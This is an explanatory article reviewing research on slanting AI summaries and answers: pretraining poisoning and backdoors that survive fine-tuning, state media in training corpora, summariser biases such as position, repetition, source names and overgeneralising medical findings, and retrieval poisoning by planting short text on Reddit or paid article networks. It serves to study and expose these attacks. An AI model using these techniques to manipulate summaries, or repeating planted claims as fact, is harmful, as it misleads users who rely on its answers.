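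Some developers also have an LLM rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects several kinds of poison by having GPT-4o mini rewrite pages that contained them. Strings of random characters survived on 1.2% of pages, while claims that one company or product is better than another survived on 65.3%. A rewriter should tidy a text's form but keep its meaning, which gibberish lacks, and a sentence praising Citroën's suspension looks like any other opinion. On pages where a trigger preceded a harmful answer, the answer survived 70.0% of the time and the trigger only 6.7%.

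Rewriting would therefore remove most of the poison used in the 250-document experiment, but leave most of the kind that could slant a summary.

### Does the count hold for a preference?

Creating a standing preference, meaning one that needs no trigger, may well take more than 250 documents. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so nothing in the corpus contradicts the backdoor. But any large corpus contains a lot of text about Boeing and Airbus, and a larger corpus contains more, so the amount of poison needed to favour one of them might grow with the training data.

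Graf and colleagues tested preferences directly, using three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety or cost. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the poisoned text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean instructions and conversations.

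The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about half the time, and the clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after | Share of the 0.1% effect retained |
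|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the results fit the idea of a near-constant count better than one might expect. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage means more poison for a larger model, and a fair comparison needs runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% saw about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, despite training on 11 times as much text. Other runs match less well. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with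 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 with 520,000. Each of these amounts is still equivalent to thousands of short comments.

Fine-tuning then removed most of the preference, especially in the larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%. What remained in the largest model may be partly noise, since 0.01% poison left a slightly bigger shift (3.3 points) than 0.1% did. Poison written as plain prose, without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", is the hardest to filter out. It shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and by -0.3 afterwards.

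Earlier results were less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and 50 factual errors in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models still leaned consistently towards the planted answers after two stages of clean fine-tuning. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, and the team tested smaller amounts only for gibberish output, which persisted at 0.001%. The effect of model size is also unsettled, because Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a triggered behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean fine-tuning better in larger models.

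A preference may not build up gradually. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of models given further pretraining on false statements, reports long periods without change followed by sudden switches to the false answer. The models adopted some statements much more easily than others at the same level of exposure. A campaign could therefore appear to achieve nothing until slightly more text makes the model switch, and success with one claim would be weak evidence that another would succeed.

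Later training can also introduce preferences. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand and then to recommend one in each of 42 categories. In 26 categories, the most common recommendation was not the brand the models usually named. For running shoes, they usually named Nike but recommended Brooks. In three open models whose training stages Parikh could examine, the recommended brand gained 11 to 24 percentage points over the best-known one during preference optimisation, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. Yet the training data for that stage hardly mentioned the brands. In one set of 260,000 answer pairs, the preferred answer named the recommended brand only three times.

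Pretraining still matters, because the models already associated the recommended brands with advice before this stage. But a company that planted praise in the pretraining data could not count on later training to preserve it. The company-preference test also measured only which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, so whether such a preference would appear in a summary remains untested.

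### State media already in the data

Governments publish far more text than a comment campaign could. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media websites in FineWeb, a family of open training corpora made from Common Crawl. Its definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls.

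In the English data, government-controlled outlets rose from 39% of state media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Their share of all English pages rose much less, from about 0.14% to 0.18%, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The recent jump in their share of state media pages came mainly from independent publishers blocking crawlers. The figures also depend on how one classifies the outlets. Li and colleagues applied labels from 2025 to every year, and with labels from 2022 the rise is from 33% to 82%.

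State media are much more prominent in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. In Chinese, their websites account for only 0.2%.

Counting websites misses text that other sites copy. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open corpus, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for an official app. It found long overlapping passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the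 text reached the corpus through other pages.

None of this requires an intention to influence AI, and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional. But the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, was almost certainly designed to shape LLMs' answers, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny part of an archive that adds roughly 2 billion items a month, but it is far more than 250.

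A text's presence in Common Crawl doesn't prove that a model trained on it, because developers filter what they take from the archive. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes screening out Russian state propaganda. To test whether a model had trained on particular articles, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, their opening sentences and checked whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A failed test is weak evidence that a text was absent, since models memorise only part of their training data. Most of the Pravda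 articles were too recent to test, because the model's training data ended in December 2023.

DFRLab also found that the way a website happens to be built can affect whether its propaganda gets into training data. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, uses scripts to load the articles on many of its sites. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved only empty pages from them. Paid press releases on Glassbridge sites didn't depend on scripts, and the model could reproduce some of them, including one for a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War.

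### What this means for commercial models

A model that can recite an RT article won't necessarily repeat its views when answering questions. To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news scripted by the state, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates, and a third on randomly selected other Chinese web pages. They then gave each version ordinary fine-tuning in English.

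All three versions became more favourable to the Chinese government when questioned in Chinese, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. State media can therefore cause a slant that survives fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't measure how large that slant is in normal training, because the articles were concentrated at the end of training and Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before.

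The evidence is less direct for commercial models because their developers don't publish the training data. Waight and colleagues gave several commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. They had therefore probably seen the state media phrases in training.

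The team also put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Human raters, who didn't know which language each answer had come from, judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government than its answer to the English one 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they did so about 50% of the time. An LLM judge found the same tendency in GPT-4o and two Claude models, including on questions from real users. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the language comparison and the phrase test on models that were current in 2026.

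Waight and colleagues measured the difference between languages but inferred its cause. People who write in Chinese may simply be more favourable to China, even when the state doesn't influence what they write. Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text. A comparison of 37 countries, each with a language used mostly in that country, also found that where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. The second finding is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone.

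Even if state media are the cause, they are unusual outsiders because they have decades of output and can silence competing accounts. Their influence doesn't show that a company or a small campaign could do the same. A chatbot repeating a claim from the Pravda network wouldn't settle the question either, because a chatbot with web access may have just fetched the page rather than learned the claim in training.

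## Which regular biases of summarisers can a writer exploit?

A writer can also slant a summary without changing the training data, by presenting a point in a form that summarisers tend to favour. If a model uses the opening of a document more than the middle, the writer can move a sentence to the opening. The writer doesn't need access to the model or an explanation of its behaviour. Many models are also open to the public, so a writer can paste in a draft and see which parts appear in the summary.

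When nobody plans around a bias of this kind, it mostly helps different speakers at random. It becomes a means of manipulation when the same person takes the favoured position every time.

### Position and order

Position bias is a model's tendency to use material more or less depending on where it appears in the input. In a 2024 experiment separate from their poisoning work, Thota and Nilizadeh tested whether an attacker could use this bias to keep a sentence out of a summary. Their hypothetical attacker spreads a false story and wants to keep it out of the summaries that fact-checkers read. They gave three chatbots sets of news articles, altered the lead (the opening sentences) of the first article, and counted how often that lead still appeared in the summary.

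| Change | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Lead sentence paraphrased | 83.5% | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Letters swapped for lookalikes | 37.3% | 67.5% | 28.8% |
| Lead sentence moved to the end of the article | 28.7% | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| Whole article moved to the end of the set | 21.7% | 19.0% | 11.9% |

Moving a sentence leaves its content unchanged, so the large drops in the last two rows show how much the chatbots' choice of sentences depended on position. The effect of the lookalike letters is harder to interpret, because a summary that made the same point in ordinary letters might not have counted as a match. All three chatbots are long out of date.

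An article's position in the input can also affect how much weight a summariser gives it. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. The overviews were slightly closer to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and measures of word overlap and factual consistency showed no significant effect. A reader is unlikely to notice a tilt this small in one overview, but a service that always put the same publisher first would repeat it in every overview.

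In the closest test to a real meeting, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech. Speakers scored badly if the summary left them out or credited their arguments to someone else.

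Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late speakers and left out many of those in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues' coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 imply a score of about 0.46 at the start of a debate, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end. GPT-5 had the weakest bias, with 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the pattern.

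However, the speeches stayed in their real order, and the people who open a parliamentary debate are often presenting the proposal, so some of the advantage of speaking early may come from what they said. A participant in an ordinary meeting can choose when to speak, but a web author can arrange only the page itself and usually can't control where it appears among the documents a system retrieves.

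### Repetition

Repeating a claim can make a model more likely to accept it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and asked which value was correct. When the tables came from different kinds of source, most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users.

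The researchers then included the social media user's table twice. This moved the models' answers towards the user's version by about 30 percentage points on average, and every model now favoured it over the government's. Two identical tables from two different users moved the answers by 34 points, but a single table that named both users as its sources moved them by only 6. The number of times the text appeared therefore mattered much more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models not to let simple repetition influence their answers reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

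Other models may react differently. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play social media users, showed them the same statement in five successive news feeds, and then asked them to rate the truth of that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the ratings in three small open models, especially for statements they would otherwise have rated as less true, but had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

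Neither experiment involved writing a summary. In a summary, repetition could affect which points are included and how much emphasis each one gets. A developer can't just tell the model to ignore repetition, because a fair summary of opinions reflects how often each one occurs. Twenty-five traders who each mention deliveries once deserve more space than one trader who mentions them 25 times, but a summariser can tell these cases apart only if it has a record of who made each comment.

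### Speaking for the notetaker

In an October 2025 essay, Evron and Schneier describe what they call "AI summarization optimization", which combines several of these techniques. The participants they describe speak early or when the discussion changes topic, keep their statements short, repeat them, and contrast what supposedly matters with what doesn't. One of their examples plays down a cost overrun by presenting efficiency gains as what matters.

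Such participants would also use cue phrases, such as "key takeaway" and "action item". Many notetakers organise their minutes under headings with these names, so a sentence that already reads like an entry is easy to include. Cue phrases mainly affect which statements are included, but they can also affect the wording if the notetaker copies the speaker's verdict. In another of the essay's examples, a speaker announces that "the key outcome was overwhelmingly positive client feedback". A notetaker that repeats this sentence records the speaker's opinion as an outcome of the meeting.

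The evidence for these techniques varies. The advice about timing is consistent with the experiments on position, and the advice about repetition has some support from work on question answering. For cue phrases, Evron and Schneier cite early research in which models trained to reconstruct summary-like sentences gave such sentences too much weight, but they give no figure for how much a phrase helps. Their claim that people will adopt these habits is a prediction.

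Colleagues have to listen to attempts to game the notetaker, which may limit the practice. Evron and Schneier think colleagues will disapprove of obvious attempts. Less obvious ones would be hard to criticise, because stating the main point first and naming the next steps clearly is also ordinary advice for running a good meeting.

### What one participant could gain

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a notetaker with a strong position bias includes 60% of the points made at the start of a meeting, 30% of those made in the middle and 40% of those made at the end. Another notetaker has a weak bias, with rates of 45%, 40% and 38%. A participant wants the minutes to mention a particular risk.

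| What the participant does | Chance of inclusion, strong bias | Chance of inclusion, weak bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions it once, in the middle | 30% | 40% |
| Mentions it once, at the start | 60% | 45% |
| Mentions it twice, both times in the middle | 51% | 64% |
| Mentions it at the start and at the end | 76% | 66% |

The figures for two mentions assume that the notetaker includes or leaves out each one independently. With a strong bias, a mention in the middle has a 70% chance of being left out, so the chance that both are left out is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that at least one is included is 51%. A real summariser reads both mentions together, so the gain could be smaller, or larger if the model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

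With the strong position bias, moving the point to the start doubles its chance of being included, so over 20 meetings it would appear in about 12 sets of minutes instead of 6. With the weak bias, moving it adds only 5 percentage points, but repeating it adds 24. People could therefore still benefit from repeating themselves if position bias were removed.

Minutes have limited space, so this gain may reduce other people's chances of inclusion. If the participant swaps places with whoever would have spoken first, that person's chance falls from 60% to 30% under the strong bias. Only one person can open the meeting, so the advantage also depends on others not doing the same.

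### Confident claims and lost qualifiers

Adding statistics and citations to a text is a known technique in generative engine optimisation. Evron and Schneier mention it as a precursor of what they expect in meetings, but say such techniques are largely experimental and have limited effect. A precise number might help a sentence get selected because it is easy to copy into a summary, and a confident sentence has fewer qualifications for the model to preserve. Evron and Schneier report no measurements of either effect.

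There is much better evidence that summarisers make cautious claims sound broader. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals, and 600 on 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, put a past finding in the present tense, or recommended an action.

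On the medical abstracts, the three worst models were DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. These percentages reflect how many more summaries than abstracts had generalised conclusions. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds were about twice as high as with a simple request for a summary.

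Some of these changes are slight, such as turning "was associated with" into "is associated with". The study counted this as an overgeneralisation but did not assess whether the broader claim was true. Other changes could mislead a doctor. One abstract reported that certain doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary omitted the doses and the time limit and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group.

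A press office could exploit this tendency, though Peters and Chin-Yee did not study manipulation. It could publish a statement with all the necessary qualifications and expect many summaries to omit some of them. Those summaries would be slanted in selection, by leaving out a limitation, and in wording, by presenting one trial's result as a general fact. If anyone complained, the press office could point to its own carefully worded statement.

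### Trusted names

The name attached to a text can influence whether a model selects it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. When the models chose from real articles from a news aggregator, the outlet affected their choices more than the content did, and telling them to disregard their source preferences had little effect.

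The preferences also depended on the topic. When the models chose research papers for a seminar, they picked those labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health but only 19% for computer vision. A writer therefore benefits most from a name that carries authority on the subject.

Most writers can't publish under such a name, but they can try to get a newspaper to report their claim, or quote an official body that agrees with them. Even an obscure source may help. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested favoured information with a named source over information marked as having no source, even though the names were invented. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

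Khan and colleagues warn that dishonest writers could imitate a trusted name, because models don't always connect an organisation with its online identities. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name, but only 53% under its handle on X. If a model responds to the familiar form of a name without checking who is using it, a convincing imitation might receive some of the same preference.

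The model had to choose in all of these tasks, so they show an effect on selection. The same preference could also give the trusted outlet more weight in a summary of several sources, but the experiments did not measure that.

### AI-written text

Models often favour text written by models. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models judging summaries preferred AI-generated ones to human-written ones, even when another model had generated them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), models systematically chose résumés they had written over equivalent human-written ones, and differences in quality did not explain the result.

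*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined the data from an earlier study of "AI–AI bias" and found that models shared a preference for AI-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. A manipulator might therefore be able to exploit this bias by rewriting a product description or a consultation response with any popular chatbot, without knowing which model the summariser uses.

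This bias, too, affects selection, and the evidence comes from choices between complete texts. A summariser that reads ten reviews doesn't have to choose one, so an AI-written review may have less of an advantage in a summary. The bias can also favour people who aren't trying to manipulate anything and use a chatbot only to correct their grammar.

### Have newer models outgrown these biases?

In question answering, the best models now show little position bias. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the document with the answer was in the middle of the input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with 20 documents, placing the one with the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek models'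 results varied even less by position when the models reasoned at length before answering.

The improvement is less complete in other tasks. GPT-5.2's score on multiple-choice questions in Chinese still varied by 20.8 points depending on which option was correct. *MGAL* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on long documents, found that accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle when the task concerned single words or paragraphs. But most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence.

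Question answering is also an easier test than summarising. A model that reads everything carefully will find the answer wherever it appears, but careful reading alone doesn't determine which of many acceptable summaries to write.

Recent results on summaries are mixed. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise sets of news articles in four different orders and found that the order had no significant effect on quality or political fairness. But each set contained fewer than 5,000 words, which is shorter than many meeting transcripts.

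*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested newer models on sets of videos. With pairs of short clips of household activities, GPT-5.4 covered the first clip better and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second. The difference was about 15% of the two clips' combined coverage for GPT-5.4 and 18% for Gemini. With pairs of news clips, it was under 0.3% for both. Each setting used only 27 groups of videos, so chance may explain part of the variation. No position was best for every model and type of material, so a manipulator would have to test the exact combination.

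Position bias remains strong when a model has to choose between two similar texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models had to choose the better summary in each pair. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120b, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. This could matter in a system that writes several drafts and has a model pick one to publish.

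Some of the other biases are stronger in larger or newer models. Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, and the preference for résumés a model had written itself also grew with model size. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models mostly overgeneralised more than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than most of its contemporaries. They suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training.

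Position bias may come largely from failing to use the whole input, and more capable models fail in this way less often. A model can learn from its training data and raters to favour a famous journal or a confident sentence, so greater capability won't necessarily remove these preferences. But most tests of them used models from 2025 or earlier, and later training may have changed the preferences.

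A product may also use a weaker model than the best one available. For example, an AI notetaker might run a small model with extended reasoning switched off to save time and money. Li and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model without extended reasoning still had a position gap of 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish.

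## How does text planted on the web end up in AI answers?

Text written to suit a summariser's biases can reach it through training data or web retrieval. Training is the slower and less certain route, because the text has to pass a developer's filters and can't affect users until a new model comes out. With retrieval, planted content can appear in a search assistant's answers within a day. Retrieval doesn't change the model itself, so a developer who tested it without web access would find nothing wrong. The effect should also be easier to undo than poisoned training data, since it depends on the page staying in the search results.

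### An invented hot dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a single article on his personal website, which doesn't get much traffic. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put him first and cited a contest in South Dakota that had never happened. In Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

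Germain also made up a ranking of traffic police officers who hula-hoop. When the interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI Overview described a nonexistent sergeant in Portland who used hoops to direct traffic.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, wrote an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. He suspects this was because more pages mentioned his claim, including a few blog posts and his own BBC article about the stunt. The BBC article said that the ranking was false, so debunking a planted claim may help keep it in AI answers.

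### Data voids

Germain had chosen a subject with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. Researchers call a topic a data void when credible sources have written little or nothing about it, so a search returns whatever else there is. Ordinary search engines have the same problem, but they show readers the page that makes the claim. Someone who found the ranking on Germain's own website could guess that he was biased. An AI answer can repeat the ranking in neutral wording, and Germain notes that few people click on the links.

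Some data voids exist because few people care about the subject. Publishers create others by blocking AI systems. A memo by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a finding by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their articles to answer questions. State media, by contrast, are usually free to read.

A manipulator can also create a void by inventing the subject. If it is a product, no customer has used it, so none can contradict the articles about it. In March 2026, China Central Television showed an industry insider doing this with a fitness wristband that had impossible technical features. He used special software to generate more than ten articles about it, and two AI models ranked it highly within days, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

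### The same few pages

Questions about popular products are not data voids, so a new page about antivirus software has to compete with thousands of others. Nobody can predict a deep research agent's searches exactly, which seems to make the attacker's task even harder. But an attacker may not need a new page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that for many topics these searches keep returning the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to some of them.

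The Cornell Tech team asked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including dating apps, brunch restaurants and how to cancel an internet contract. Platforms with user-written content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of those user-written pages. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, at least one user-written page came up for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products.

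Many questions within a topic were rephrasings of one another, so some overlap is unsurprising. The overlap still helps an attacker, because real users also ask the same thing in different words. The team chose topics on which people often consult forums and manipulation could be profitable, so the percentages don't describe web searches in general.

For commercial systems, the researchers could see only the pages that the finished reports cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research. OpenAI's Deep Research cited three such pages in 176 reports, or 0.4% of its citations, although it may have read others without citing them.

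### The effect of 13 added words

To test an attack without touching the live web, Zhang and colleagues wrote software that intercepted search results before they reached the agent. Only when the results included the chosen page did the software add about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows. In one run, the resulting report listed a made-up Mexican restaurant near Austin alongside real ones, described it as "highly recommended" and cited a Reddit thread as the source.

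Success required two things: the search had to return the altered page, which the researchers call exposure, and the report had to mention the invented name. There were no mentions without exposure, so:

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure})$$

For Co-STORM, this gives 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307. The results for one altered page per topic were:

| System | Exposure | Mentions, all runs | Mentions, exposed runs only |
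|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cited the attacker's text. In the detailed results, that range is the share of exposed runs in which the report mentioned the invented name. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22% to 37% of the time, rising to 33% to 46% when the attacker altered three pages instead of one.

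When the planted text reached the systems, they mentioned an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency.

When an agent reads whole pages, a short planted passage competes with more text. In a further test, the team added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, and this planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. The invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

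After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that people were already planting text there to influence AI answers, and the moderators changed their practices. The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions adapted from posts on similar forums. Altering a single page led Co-STORM to mention a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. The rate was lower than in the main experiment mostly because the questions were more varied, so the altered page came up only 21.5% of the time.

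Zhang and colleagues measured the success rates on research prototypes running GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, rather than on commercial systems. Google and OpenAI run their searches on their own servers, where an outsider can't intercept the results, so the team could have tested those systems only by posting false recommendations on real websites, which it considered unethical. The simulation also left out moderators, who might have deleted the planted comments. On the other hand, the team always put the planted text last, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, which may have lowered the success rates.

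### Leaving out user-written sources

An agent could avoid the attack by ignoring platforms where anyone can post. When the researchers blocked eight such platforms in Co-STORM, the system did not search for replacements. It used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and its reports shrank from 547 words to 514.

The team concludes that blocking makes reports worse, but it measured only small declines. An LLM judge's average rating fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Zhang and colleagues argue that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't fully capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question such as how to cancel a contract, where former customers may know things that the company's website leaves out. Blocking also doesn't keep out content planted on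 an ordinary website like Germain's.

The researchers also tried to detect the planted text and the reports it had influenced, but their filters were unreliable, partly because the planted text was more fluent than genuine comments.

### A network of paid articles

In China, companies sell GEO openly. A three-month subscription to such tools costs about $520 to $4,765, according to The Cipher Brief. One provider told Chinese state media that it had served more than 200 clients and guaranteed them a top-three place on any AI platform.

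In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such operation. Because the accounts involved don't disclose that they work together, the researchers paid a vendor for two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. They then looked up the other brands that these accounts promoted, searched for more accounts that promoted the same brands, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network only if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

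The search led to 3,755 accounts on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid placements. Except for two articles they had bought themselves, they inferred payment from titles, wording and the accounts' histories. A human annotator agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles. The rule for identifying accounts is harder to judge, because the sample used to check it contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of them. The search also missed accounts, including an estimated third of those it could have reached on Bilibili.

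Most of the articles for smaller brands promote ordinary goods and services, though 17% are for health products and 14% for financial services. The accounts often look like news outlets or experts, but the median one on Bilibili has nine followers, so the articles are unlikely to be meant for subscribers. The articles are increasingly rankings and buying guides that put the client at the top. On the main Bilibili accounts, their share rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Their titles often repeat a question a buyer is likely to ask and include the current year.

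For one client, a bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles over about two years. Many of the articles ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin, an assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, repeated this ranking in two of its three answers to a question about road bikes. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

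### Do the paid articles change the answers?

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants for recommendations in categories where the network's clients advertise. In a first round, they traced 1,580 cited pages. Known network accounts had written 4.5% of them, a figure that misses undiscovered accounts. Including copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2%. Including every page that named the client raised it to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage.

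A second round covered 14 clients with long campaigns and compared each with a leading brand in its category. Answers named the client 52% of the time and the leader 68% of the time. With only 14 questions, this difference is not statistically significant. The table combines the two rounds and leaves out Metaso, an AI search engine that gave too few answers in the second round.

| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | Including copies | Including all pages that name the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
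|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
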